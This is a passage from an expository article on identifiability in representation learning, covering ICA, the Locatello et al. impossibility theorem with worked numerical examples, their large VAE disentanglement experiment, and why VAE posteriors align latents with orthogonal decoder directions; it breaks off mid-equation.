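# Identifiability in causal representation learning and the limits of unsupervised disentanglement

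## What does it mean for a latent variable to be identifiable?

A statistical model is identifiable when no two settings of its unknown quantities produce the same data, so that enough data would in principle determine those quantities. In representation learning, a neural network compresses images, sensor readings or text into a list of numbers. Researchers would like those numbers to match latent variables, which are quantities that are not observed directly but help to generate the observations, such as the position of an object in a photograph. Identifiability theory establishes when this match is guaranteed. In causal representation learning, the latent variables influence one another, and researchers also try to recover the pattern of influence.

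Suppose a robot relies on a world model, a learned model that encodes camera images into a latent state and predicts how that state will change. The robot's engineers find that one number in the state rises and falls with the distance to an obstacle on every test they run. That number still may not be the distance. If all the tests took place under the same lighting, a number equal to distance plus brightness would pass them just as well, but it would give the robot the wrong distance once the lights were dimmed. Further tests would expose this mixture only if somebody thought to vary the lighting. Identifiability theory instead concerns whether any model that fits the data could contain such a mixture.

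### A scene with two factors

In a simple example, two true factors generate each image of a room containing a single box: the box's distance from the camera, z₁, and the room's brightness, z₂. For convenience, we rescale both to have mean zero and standard deviation one. The mixing function g turns z = (z₁, z₂) into an image x = g(z). *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) compares g to the rendering of a 3D scene. A developer trains an encoder f to map the image to learned latents.

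We don't know the rendering function g, so we can't check the encoder f against it directly. Instead, we study the composed map h = f∘g, which takes the true factors to the learned latents. If h(z) = z, the encoder has undone the rendering perfectly. If h(z) = (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂), the latents still contain all the information about the scene, but each one mixes the two true factors.

*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) points out that a representation that mixes position with illumination can predict the scene as well as one that separates them. Predictive accuracy therefore does not reveal the mixing, but a controller that is allowed to change only one latent of the mixed representation cannot move the object without also changing the lighting.

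### The formal definition

The standard definition treats a model as a family of probability distributions P_θ, one for each value of the parameters θ. The model is identifiable if the map from parameters to distributions is injective, meaning that P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate this with coins. For an ordinary biased coin, θ is the probability of heads, which can be estimated from a long enough run of tosses. Suppose instead that a program draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so it is the same for μ = 1 and σ = 2 as for μ = 2 and σ = 4. This model is not identifiable, and no algorithm can recover μ and σ from the tosses, however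 many there are.

For a latent-variable model, θ covers both the mixing function g and the distribution of the factors. Requiring θ to be strictly unique is usually too strong, because if we swap the labels of the two factors or measure distance in feet, a compensating change in g leaves every image unchanged. In *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, Kori and Russo (2026) describe a robot at a table with a red block and a blue block. Two world models can store the blocks in opposite slots and still make identical predictions and decisions.

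Identifiability is therefore usually relaxed to mean recovery up to an equivalence class. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, group together all parameter settings that yield the same distribution of observations, and call a model strongly identifiable only if each group has a single member. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, define the relaxed version in terms of the encoder. If g maps factors to observations, an encoder f identifies the factors up to a given class of transformations when f∘g belongs to that class. An identifiability theorem thus gives a set of assumptions and the class up to which the factors can be recovered under them, and the result is stronger when the class is smaller.

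### The ladder of ambiguities

The classes that recur in this literature run roughly from strongest to weakest.

| What stays ambiguous | Example of learned latents | What a reader of one latent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (exact recovery) | (z₁, z₂) | The box's distance, in its original units |
| Order and scale | (−2z₂, 3z₁) | One factor; a few labelled scenes settle which one, its sign and its units |
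| A rotation or reflection | ((z₁ + z₂)/√2, (z₁ − z₂)/√2) | A blend of distance and brightness |
| An invertible linear map | (2z₁ + z₂, z₁ + 2z₂) | A blend, in a space that also stretches some differences between scenes more than others |
| Mixing inside a block | If position has two coordinates: two latents that scramble them, and one for brightness | Something about position and nothing about lighting, or the reverse |
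| Any invertible map | z turned through an angle that grows with its distance from the average scene | Nothing dependable, although all the latents together still determine the scene |

The order is only rough, because neither block identifiability nor linear identifiability implies the other. Block identifiability rules out any mixing between position and lighting but allows arbitrary nonlinear transformations within the position block. Linear identifiability allows mixing among all the latent variables, but only linear mixing.

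The second row also has a looser form, in which each latent is an invertible function of one factor, not necessarily a multiple of it. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) treats this as the simplest and most interpretable target. A latent equal to z₁³ would still rank scenes correctly by distance, but equal steps in the latent would not correspond to equal steps across the floor. Both forms count as component-wise identifiability because each latent corresponds to one factor.

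The serious problem is rotation, which mixes distance and brightness in a single latent. A reading of 0.71 on the latent (z₁ + z₂)/√2 fits both a box one standard deviation further away than usual in ordinary light and a box at the usual distance in a room one standard deviation brighter. Someone with labelled scenes can undo the rotation by fitting a linear probe, which is a regression from all the latents to a known factor, but this doesn't help someone who reads or adjusts only one latent.

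How much an ambiguity in the latent variables matters depends on how they are used. Xi and Bloem-Reddy propose judging an ambiguity by whether it changes the output of the task at hand. For example, rotating the latent space doesn't affect a program that only measures the distance between two scenes in that space, but it can change the output of a monitor that raises an alarm when one latent crosses a threshold.

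Much of the older literature discusses these questions as disentanglement. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Representation Learning*, trace the common definition to Bengio and co-workers. Under this definition, a single latent should be sensitive to changes in a single factor and relatively unaffected by changes in the others. Higgins and co-workers give a more formal definition, which starts from the transformations possible in the world, such as moving the box or dimming the light, and requires each part of the representation to respond to only one kind of transformation. Both definitions assume the factors are independent. Later work dropped that assumption for cases such as a swinging pendulum, where the lamp's position and the pendulum's angle together determine where the shadow falls.

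Disentanglement and identifiability are easily confused. Disentanglement describes a single representation, which a model may have learned by chance. Identifiability concerns all the solutions that fit the data, so recovering an identifiable latent variable doesn't depend on which of those solutions the model happens to find.

### Scoring recovery

When researchers know the true factors, usually because they built the simulator, they can measure how closely an encoder recovers them. The most common score for component-wise recovery is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) defines it as the average absolute correlation between factors and latents, under the one-to-one matching that makes this average largest. Swapped and rescaled latents score 1. The rotated pair in the table scores 0.71 when the two factors are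 uncorrelated. Researchers often also report R², the share of a factor's variance that a regression on all the latents explains. R² is 1 for the same rotated pair because the two latents together retain all the information about the factors. A high R² with a lower MCC therefore typically indicates a linear mixture.

MCC can also be high when the encoder has not recovered the true factors. Joshi and colleagues prove that it approaches 1 for an entangled encoder as the true factors become strongly correlated. In the table's linear mixture, 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂ score 0.89 when distance and brightness are uncorrelated and 0.99 when they correlate at 0.9, although the encoder is the same. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments with constructed encoders, MCC also stayed at 1.0 when the encoder dropped all but one of the factors, because the score counted only matched pairs. With half as many latents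 as samples, pure noise scored 0.83. They recommend reporting a random encoder's score next to the real one.

### Infinite data and perfect training

The definitions above compare whole probability distributions, but in practice only a sample is available. Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, calls identifiability a population notion, meaning that the theory assumes the distribution of observations is known exactly. Results about trained encoders usually also assume that training has reached the best possible value of its objective. Xi and Bloem-Reddy note that no finite dataset attains identifiability in this sense, but that the usual proofs that an estimate improves with more data depend on it. Among work on finite data, *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) derives bounds on the number of samples needed, but it keeps the assumptions that make the factors recoverable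 in the limit of infinite data.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) loosens the definition by allowing an error of up to a tolerance ε. It also separates two claims that earlier papers tended to merge. Statistical identifiability means that repeated training runs yield the same latents, up to a simple transformation. Structural identifiability means that the latents match the factors that generated the data. Only structural identifiability answers the question about the obstacle, since two runs could learn exactly the same mixture of distance and brightness.

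Even statistical identifiability holds only approximately in practice. Nelson and colleagues compared two independently trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The average mismatch between the two models' latents was 0.219 of the diameter of the latent space after the best reordering, and 0.131 after the best linear map.

### Linear ICA and its Gaussian exception

The first major success was independent component analysis (ICA). Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, defined it as the search for a linear transformation that makes the resulting components as statistically independent as possible. The scene fits this setting if two sensors replace the camera and each reports a weighted sum of the box's distance and the room's brightness. The mixing function is then an invertible matrix A, and x = Az. Comon showed that if the factors are independent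 and not Gaussian, they can be recovered up to order and scale.

To see why this result is plausible, suppose distance and brightness are independent and uniformly distributed, so that a scatter plot of many scenes fills a square. Rotating the plot by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond. In the diamond, an extreme value of one rotated latent forces the other towards zero, so the rotated latents are dependent and ICA can reject them.

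Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof, which for two factors fits in a few lines. One can first rescale the sensor readings so that they are uncorrelated with unit variance, which leaves only a rotation by some angle φ (or a reflection, which works the same way) between true and candidate latents. Write q₁ and q₂ for the densities of the two factors. If the candidates are independent too, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum of one term for each, and its mixed second derivative is zero everywhere. Working that derivative out gives

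sin φ · cos φ · [(log q₂)″(z₂) − (log q₁)″(z₁)] = 0 for all z₁ and z₂.

Either φ is a multiple of 90 degrees, in which case the candidates are the true factors up to order and sign, or the bracket is always zero. Because z₁ and z₂ vary separately, the bracket can always be zero only if both second derivatives equal the same constant. A density whose logarithm has a constant second derivative is Gaussian, so this requires both factors to be Gaussian. The method fails in that case, but it still works if only one factor is Gaussian, because the other's second derivative is not constant.

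The scatter plot is round because the joint density of two independent standard Gaussians is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the centre. Rotating the latents therefore leaves their distribution unchanged. Zheng and colleagues conclude more generally that no objective computed from the distribution of the latents alone can detect the rotation.

This problem matters in practice because many deep generative models give their latents a Gaussian distribution by design, as Hyvärinen and colleagues observe. Some recent guarantees for world models likewise hold only up to a rotation of the true factors. The problem is worse when the mixing function g is nonlinear, because independence then no longer identifies the true factors, whatever their distribution.

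### When the factors influence each other

ICA assumes independent factors, and real ones often are not. Put a window behind the box, so that the further the box stands from the camera, the more daylight it blocks. A structural causal model describes such a system with one equation per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term of its own:

z₁ := u₁ and z₂ := −0.8 z₁ + 0.6 u₂.

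The noise terms u₁ and u₂ are independent and stand for everything else that affects distance and brightness. The causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect, here z₁ → z₂.

Passively observing both variables may not reveal the direction of the arrow between them. If the noise is Gaussian, the reversed model, in which brightness drives distance with the same coefficient of −0.8, produces exactly the same data. Interventions can reveal the direction. A perfect intervention sets a variable from outside and removes the influence of its causes. If we cover the window and light the room with a lamp on a random setting, brightness no longer varies with the box's distance. If we instead place the box at random, which is also a perfect intervention, brightness still varies with distance. This difference shows that distance drives brightness. A soft intervention changes how a variable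 behaves but leaves some of its causes' influence in place, as when somebody adds a flickering lamp and leaves the window uncovered.

Causal representation learning must solve this problem from the images alone. In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) aim to recover the factors up to order and an invertible rescaling of each, together with the graph under the same relabelling. They also describe a rival solution that makes this difficult. Because u₁ and u₂ determine z₁ and z₂, they also determine the image, so an encoder could output these noise terms and pair them with a graph that has no arrows. Its second latent would be the room's brightness after accounting for the daylight that the box blocks. The flickering lamp would not rule out this solution, because a soft intervention that alters only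 u₂ is equally consistent with the true and rival solutions.

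## Why can the true factors not be recovered from unlabelled data alone?

Linear ICA can reject a wrong unmixing because the resulting latents depend on one another. In camera images, however, moving a box or dimming a lamp changes pixel values in curved and interacting ways, so the mixing function g is nonlinear rather than a weighted sum, and an encoder that undoes it must be nonlinear too. Nonlinear ICA still assumes that the factors are independent but allows g to be any smooth, invertible function. Independence then no longer guarantees that the true factors have been recovered, because a nonlinear encoder can produce independent latents that still mix them.

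Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the problem to a construction that Darmois published in 1952. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing functions are unrestricted. These solutions differ by much more than order and scale, the only ambiguities in the linear case. Later work usually cites the full 1999 paper, *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis: Existence and uniqueness results*.

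### Building independent components from any data

Height and weight illustrate the construction. Taller people weigh more on average, so the two are dependent. We can replace each person's weight with their weight percentile among people of the same height. A tall person is as likely as a short one to be at the 80th percentile for their height, so height and percentile are independent.

The same trick works on any two sensor readings x₁ and x₂ that vary continuously. Define

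y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁) and y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

Here y₁ is the fraction of all scenes in which the first sensor reads no higher than it does now. Among scenes with the same first reading, y₂ is the fraction in which the second sensor reads no higher than it does now. Whatever the first reading is, y₂ is uniform between 0 and 1, so it is independent of y₁. A third reading can be ranked among scenes that share the first two, and so on. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) reviews the 1999 proof and describes this recursion as a generalisation of Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which makes vectors perpendicular by removing from each one its overlap with the earlier ones.

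Components can be independent and still mix the true factors. Suppose the box's distance z₁ and the room's brightness z₂ are independent, and each is rescaled to be uniform between 0 and 1. The first sensor measures their sum, x₁ = z₁ + z₂, and the second measures brightness alone, x₂ = z₂. In a scene with distance 0.4 and brightness 0.2, the readings are 0.6 and 0.2. The sum is at most 0.6 in 18% of scenes, so y₁ = 0.18. Among scenes whose sum is exactly 0.6, brightness is uniform between 0 and 0.6, so y₂ = 0.2/0.6 ≈ 0.33. If the room brightens to 0.4 and the box stays where it is, y₁ becomes 0.32 and y₂ becomes 0.50. Both components change although only brightness did, even though y₁ and y₂ are exactly independent across all scenes.

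Applying the recipe to the same sensors in the opposite order recovers the true factors perfectly. The first component is the percentile of brightness, which is brightness itself. Among scenes with a given brightness, the other sensor's reading is distance plus a constant, so the second component is distance. But both orders yield two independent, uniform components, so a test of independence cannot show which order is correct.

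The sensors in this example are linear, and linear ICA would have found the factors. It could not have returned the wrong solution, because computing y₂ = z₂/(z₁ + z₂) requires division, which a linear unmixing cannot perform. The failure therefore comes from the wide range of functions the encoder can compute, and it can occur even when the true mixing is very simple.

### How many wrong solutions there are

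The order of the sensors is only one of the arbitrary choices. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that we can also transform the readings before starting, so practically any smooth combination of them can serve as the first "independent component". *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this result absurd, because independence alone would let us treat any observed variable, such as the value of a single pixel in an image, as one of the components.

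One can also change the components after computing them. Once they fill the unit square evenly, any map that rearranges the points but keeps them evenly spread, called a measure-preserving automorphism, produces another solution. For example, a map could rotate each ring of a disc inside the square by a different angle. The points still fill the square evenly, so the new components are still independent and uniform, but each now depends on both old ones. There are infinitely many such maps, and each gives a different answer to the nonlinear ICA problem.

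Non-Gaussianity doesn't rule out wrong answers in the nonlinear case as it did in the linear one, because stretching each component separately can give it any distribution. Even if a developer knew the exact distributions of distance and brightness, an encoder could reproduce both with independent latents and still mix the two factors in each latent.

Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) add in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* that the construction yields independent components even when the true factors are dependent. Finding independent latents with an encoder is therefore no evidence that the true factors are independent.

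All of this assumes that the observations are separate draws from one distribution, so their order carries no information. Video frames are different because each one constrains the next. In *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers, Hyvärinen summarises the 1999 result as severe non-uniqueness for data without temporal structure. He also notes that the same paper included an identifiable version that strongly restricts the nonlinearity.

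### The impossibility theorem of 2019

By the late 2010s, deep learning researchers were proposing many methods for learning disentangled representations from unlabelled images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, restated the old difficulty as a theorem that applied directly to these methods. In his doctoral thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, Locatello (2021) recalls that the project started from this theorem. The group wanted to find out which inductive bias made disentanglement possible in practice, and hoped to use the answer to build a better method.

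Their Theorem 1 concerns a vector z of d > 1 factors that are independent, so that its density is a product p(z) = p₁(z₁) · … · p_d(z_d). The factors may otherwise have any distribution. The theorem establishes that there are infinitely many bijections f, each mapping the set of possible values of z onto itself, with two properties:

∂f_i(u)/∂u_j ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every u, and

P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for every possible value u.

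Because f is a bijection, the new latents ẑ = f(z) contain the same information as the true factors z. The condition on the derivatives means every new latent depends on every true factor, which Locatello and colleagues call complete entanglement. The condition on the probabilities means ẑ and z have the same joint distribution.

To see why this prevents unsupervised learning from recovering the true factors, suppose there are two rooms, each with a box, a lamp and two dials whose settings are the true factors. In each room, an assistant sets both dials at random and a camera takes a picture. In the first room, one dial moves the box and the other dims the lamp. In the second, hidden machinery links the dials, so turning either one changes both the box's position and the lamp's brightness. If the machinery applies the inverse of f to the dial settings, the position and brightness have the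 same joint distribution as in the first room, so the two cameras produce the same distribution of pictures.

An encoder that outputs distance and brightness is perfectly disentangled in the first room and completely entangled in the second. The reverse is true of an encoder that outputs the second room's dial settings. A learning method trained only on pictures receives the same input in both cases, so it must be wrong about at least one of the rooms. As Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) emphasise in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, more pictures do not help, because both rooms produce exactly the same distribution of pictures.

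Locatello and colleagues say their result may not surprise people who know the literature on ICA or causality. The new part, in their view, is the explicit construction of two sets of latents that are fully entangled with each other in the sense used by disentanglement researchers.

### The proof, with numbers

Rotating two independent Gaussian factors leaves their distribution unchanged, as the round scatter plot showed. The proof extends this symmetry to factors with any distribution by converting them to Gaussians, rotating them and converting them back.

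F_i is the cumulative distribution function of factor i, which gives the fraction of scenes where the factor is at or below a given value. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The map has three stages.

w_i = Φ⁻¹(F_i(z_i)), v = Aw, and ẑ_i = F_i⁻¹(Φ(v_i)).

The function F_i makes each factor uniform, and Φ⁻¹ then makes it Gaussian. Both act on one factor at a time, so the factors are not yet mixed. The matrix A has no zero entries and is orthogonal, so it rotates or reflects the vector w. Since w consists of independent standard Gaussians, v does too. The last stage again acts on each coordinate separately and gives it the distribution of the original factor. Hence ẑ has the same distribution as z.

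It remains to check that every latent responds to every factor. Let φ be the standard Gaussian density. The chain rule gives

∂ẑ_i/∂z_j = A_ij · [p_j(z_j)/φ(w_j)] · [φ(v_i)/p_i(ẑ_i)].

Both brackets are positive wherever the densities are, so the derivative can vanish only if A_ij does, and A has no zero entries.

Infinitely many such matrices exist. The proof uses reflections A = I − 2aaᵀ, where the first entry of the vector a is √α and each other entry is √((1 − α)/(d − 1)). Any α strictly between 0 and 0.5 gives a matrix without zeros, and different values of α give different maps f. With two factors, a rotation also works unless its angle is a multiple of 90 degrees.

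Suppose distance and brightness are again uniform between 0 and 1, and the rotation is by 45 degrees. F_i leaves the factors unchanged because they are already uniform, so only Φ and the rotation change them.

| True distance and brightness | Converted to Gaussians | After the rotation | New latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
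| (0.5, 0.9) | (0, 1.28) | (−0.91, 0.91) | (0.18, 0.82) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (1.28, 1.28) | (0, 1.81) | (0.50, 0.97) |

The average scene in the first row keeps the same values. Moving only the box, from 0.5 to 0.9, raises both latents to 0.82. Changing only the lamp by the same amount raises one latent and lowers the other. In the last row the box is far away and the room is very bright, yet the first latent has the same value as in the average scene. A monitor that checked this latent for unusual distances would not detect that the box is far away.

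Without the conversion to Gaussians, the rotation would have turned the square into a diamond, and linear ICA could have detected the error. The conversion bends the plane so that the rotated points fill the original square evenly again. Gresele and colleagues call this map the "rotated-Gaussian" automorphism and use it as one of two standard counterexamples in nonlinear ICA, along with Darmois's construction.

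Anyone who had the true factors could easily see that the new latents are wrong. Each has an absolute correlation of about 0.69 with each factor, so the MCC would also be about 0.69. With enough labelled scenes, someone could learn the inverse of f and recover distance and brightness exactly. A developer without labels can see only that the model reproduces the pictures and that its latents are independent and uniform. The correct solution also meets these conditions.

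### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers only factorised distributions, in which the factors are independent. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result to hold for dependent factors, and Gresele and colleagues argue that Darmois's construction already provides one. The construction produces independent components from any distribution, so they conclude that no fixed assumption about the latents' distribution can be enough when the observations are independent draws. If the factors cause one another, the causal graph is also unknown, which adds further ambiguity.

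A more important limit is that the theorem concerns arbitrary generative models. It guarantees that a rival set of latents exists, but the rival needs its own mixing function, g composed with the inverse of f. If we have good reason to exclude that function, we can exclude the rival too, so the theorem doesn't contradict linear ICA. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) restates Comon's result as a comparison between two linear representations of the same data, both with independent components. For uniform factors, the theorem's rivals all require a nonlinear mixing function, so this comparison excludes them.

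There are also reasons to find some rivals implausible. Gresele and colleagues observe that the rival mixing function depends on the distribution of the factors, because it uses that distribution to convert them to Gaussians and back. The engineer who built the linkage in the second room would have had to tune it to the way the assistant happens to set the dials. If the assistant began to favour low settings, the same linkage would no longer reproduce the first room's pictures. This seems to me a weakness in treating the rivals as equally likely, but it is an argument about what kinds of worlds we should expect, and the pictures do not establish it.

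Locatello and colleagues say in both papers that real data may have structure that an algorithm can exploit. Recent work explores this possibility, still starting from their theorem. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) accepts that statistical independence is too weak and instead requires the factors to change the observation in orthogonal directions. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) likewise makes its assumption about how the factors act on the observation rather than about their distribution. Both are consistent with the theorem because each excludes some of the generative models it covers.

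The theorem also does not imply that a trained network will be entangled. Training may happen to reach the right solution, perhaps even regularly, but without labels there may be no way to tell which runs succeeded.

### Why both the model and the data need a bias

Locatello and colleagues conclude that inductive biases are necessary on both the model and the dataset. A method that strongly prefers simple explanations, for instance, would still require assumptions about the data.

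In the two-room example, suppose a developer designs a network that favours latents corresponding to separate physical changes, such as moving an object or changing the light. Given the pictures, it reliably outputs distance and brightness, which is correct in the first room. The second room produces the same distribution of pictures, so the network gives the same output, but this is wrong because the independent factors there are the dial settings. The preference makes the method consistent, but whether it is correct depends on which room produced the data.

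Suppose we know that the data came from the first room, but we train a very flexible network only to reproduce the pictures using independent latents. The network can reach the best possible score using either distance and brightness or the dial settings of the second room. Our knowledge about the room doesn't affect the result unless we build it into the architecture or the training objective.

Linear ICA requires both a bias in the model and conditions on the data. The model is biased because the algorithm searches only among linear unmixings. The data must come from sensors that combine the factors linearly, and at most one factor may be Gaussian. If the sensors are nonlinear, the algorithm will still return an answer, but Comon's theorem gives no reason to trust it.

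### An experiment with 12,000 models

The theorem doesn't show whether the methods in use around 2019 had suitable biases for the images researchers tested them on, so Locatello and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained 12,600 models, using six methods at six regularisation strengths on seven datasets, with 50 random seeds for each combination. The seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's initial weights.

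All six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE). In a VAE, the encoder maps an image to a Gaussian distribution over latents, and a decoder reconstructs the image from a sample of that distribution. The best known of the variants, β-VAE, maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The expectation measures reconstruction accuracy, and the KL term measures how far the encoder's distribution q(z|x) is from a fixed prior p(z), here a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and larger values push the latents harder towards the prior. AnnealedVAE starts with a tight limit on the information in the latents and relaxes it during training. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise total correlation, a measure of the dependence among latents. The two versions of DIP-VAE push the latents' covariance matrix towards the identity.

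The common approach is to make the latents independent over the whole dataset. By the theorem, this independence is not enough to identify the true factors. VAEs sometimes separate them anyway because their training also favours some decoders over others.

The datasets consisted mostly of synthetic images. One was dSprites, a collection of simple white shapes, and three were variants of it with random colours, background noise or patches of Munch's painting *The Scream*. The others showed cars, toys and coloured 3D objects. Six scores measured disentanglement, and computing any of them requires the true factors. The mutual information gap, for example, measures how much more information about a factor the most informative latent carries than the second most informative one.

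On average, the choice of training objective explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. The objective and the regularisation strength together explained 59%, and Locatello and colleagues attribute the remaining 41% to the random seed. In many cases a lucky run with a poor setting beat an unlucky run with a good one. The share explained by the objective varied widely between datasets. For one score, it was 89% on the *Scream* dataset but only 1% on the images of cars. Although the method mattered a great deal on some data, no method was consistently best.

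The methods did not fully achieve even the independence they were designed to produce. As regularisation increased, samples from the encoder's distribution generally became less correlated, but the total correlation of the distribution's means, which people use as the representation in practice, generally went up. The exception was the first version of DIP-VAE, which directly penalises correlation among the means.

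### Choosing a good run without labels

Developers who train many models to deal with such variation have no reliable way to pick the best one, because the disentanglement scores require labels and the quantities available without labels are poor substitutes. Locatello and colleagues compared the scores with reconstruction error, the KL term, the full training objective and total correlation, and found some correlations but no clear pattern.

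One could also tune a method on a dataset with known factors and reuse the settings elsewhere. To test this, the researchers picked a seed, score and dataset at random and found the method and regularisation strength that did best for that combination. They then compared a model trained with these settings, but with another seed, against a randomly selected model. Over 10,000 trials, they recorded how often the model with the transferred settings did at least as well.

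| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

A random choice would give about 50%, so tuning helped considerably when both the dataset and the score stayed the same, but that requires labels for the dataset of interest. When both changed, the advantage almost vanished. Good settings transferred well between dSprites and its coloured variant, whose images are nearly the same, but less consistently between the other datasets. Even with good settings, some seeds gave good results and others bad ones, and the developer could not tell which were which.

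In their 2020 commentary, Locatello and colleagues mention a newer heuristic by Duan and co-workers that selects models by their stability across runs. Agreement between runs may be useful evidence, but only about what Nelson and colleagues call statistical identifiability, because runs that share a bias can agree on the same mixture of the true factors.

### Did disentanglement reduce the need for labels later?

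One argument for disentangled representations was that they would let later models learn from fewer labelled examples. If one latent already contains the distance of the box, a classifier should need only a few examples to predict it. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training logistic regressions and gradient-boosted trees (which combine many small decision trees) to predict the true factors from each model's latents. They then divided the accuracy with 100 labelled examples by the accuracy with 10,000. A ratio close to 1 means the additional labels made little difference.

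Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. Results on Shapes3D, the dataset of coloured 3D objects, gave the argument some support, since two of the scores correlated with better efficiency for the boosted trees. The ratio is also an awkward measure because a representation that performs badly however many labels are available can still score well on it, as some AnnealedVAE models did on the *Scream* images.

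Most disentanglement scores correlated with overall accuracy on dSprites and its variants. Locatello and colleagues could not determine whether disentanglement caused the higher accuracy, because some of the scores may partly measure how much information the latents retain about the factors.

### How far the experiment reaches

Locatello and colleagues list many limitations of their study. They used only images, most of them synthetic, with a small number of discrete factors that were independent and uniformly distributed. All the models had the same convolutional architecture and ten latents. For each method, they varied only the regularisation strength and the random seed. They fixed six strengths per method in advance, so some methods might have done better with other strengths. They also wrote their own implementations, and trained DIP-VAE and β-TCVAE with smaller batches than the original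 papers used.

These limitations don't all affect the scores in the same direction. A wider search over architectures might have found a more helpful inductive bias. But the test used independent factors, which all six objectives assume, and real scenes with correlated factors would probably have been harder. The scores are for methods from 2019 and don't measure current systems.

A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), extended the experiment to more than 14,000 models, eight datasets and seven scores, and reached the same main conclusions. It also found that the scores disagreed systematically, partly because they are based on different definitions of disentanglement and partly because they estimate the relation between factors and latents in different ways.

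The negative result about later learning has held up less well. Locatello and colleagues had warned that it might change for models trained with some supervision, since the unsupervised models did not disentangle reliably. They also noted that they had not examined uses such as fairness or interpretability. Their 2020 commentary cites studies that found disentanglement useful for fair classification and abstract visual reasoning.

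Locatello reports in his thesis that, on the seven datasets he considered, labels for just 0.01% to 0.5% of the images were enough to train disentangled representations and to identify the good ones. The labels could even be imprecise.

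## Can assumptions about how observations are produced replace labels?

A few labels can determine which factors a model should learn, but only if the factors are already known and can be measured. Without labels, researchers can instead restrict the mixing function to rule out the competing models in the theorem of Locatello and colleagues. Linear ICA does this by assuming that the mixing function is linear, but images do not depend linearly on their underlying factors. Researchers have therefore looked for classes of functions broad enough to describe real images but narrow enough to exclude the competing models.

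Most of the proposed restrictions concern the Jacobian of g, the matrix of its partial derivatives, with a row for each pixel and a column for each factor. The column for distance lists how much each pixel changes when the box's distance changes slightly. Two columns are orthogonal if the products of their entries, taken pixel by pixel, add up to zero, as happens, for instance, when the two factors change different pixels.

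### Why autoencoders sometimes find the true factors

Variational autoencoders contain a restriction of this kind unintentionally. Their latents often line up with the true factors, even though the ideal VAE objective has the same value after any rotation of the latents. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) traced the alignment to a simplification in the usual implementation. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every latent but no covariances, so its distribution over latents (the posterior) has a diagonal covariance matrix. Developers probably chose this for computational convenience.

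During training, the VAE adds noise with variance σ_j² to latent j before decoding. If the decoder is a matrix with columns c₁, …, c_d, the noise increases the expected squared reconstruction error by

‖c₁‖²σ₁² + … + ‖c_d‖²σ_d².

Smaller variances would reduce this error, but the KL term adds a penalty of roughly −log σ_j² for each latent, so a given KL value fixes the product of the variances. For a fixed product, the error is smallest when all its terms are equal. The remaining error then depends on the product of the column lengths. Rotating the latents changes these lengths but not the volume of the parallelepiped that the columns span. The product of the lengths is never smaller than that volume, and equals it only when the columns are orthogonal. The error is therefore smallest when the rotation makes the columns orthogonal.

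Rolínek and colleagues give an example with columns (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1). The squared lengths are 50 and 3, and the smallest possible error for these columns is 2√(50 · 3) ≈ 24.5, times a constant set by the budget. After a 45-degree rotation, the squared lengths are 30.5 and 22.5, and the error rises to 52.4. The original columns are not quite orthogonal, and a rotation that made them orthogonal would lower the error to about 23.2. For a nonlinear decoder, the same argument applies to the Jacobian around each image.

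The experiments fit this explanation. On dSprites, a β-VAE averaged a disentanglement score of 0.33. When Rolínek and colleagues let the encoder output a full covariance matrix, the score fell to 0.12 and the decoder's columns were nearly as far from orthogonal as those of a random decoder.

Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, replaces the approximation with an exact identity. If the decoder d has Gaussian output noise of variance σ², the best covariance matrix for image x satisfies

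Σₓ⁻¹ = I + (1/βσ²) · E[JᵀJ − (x − d(z))ᵀH],

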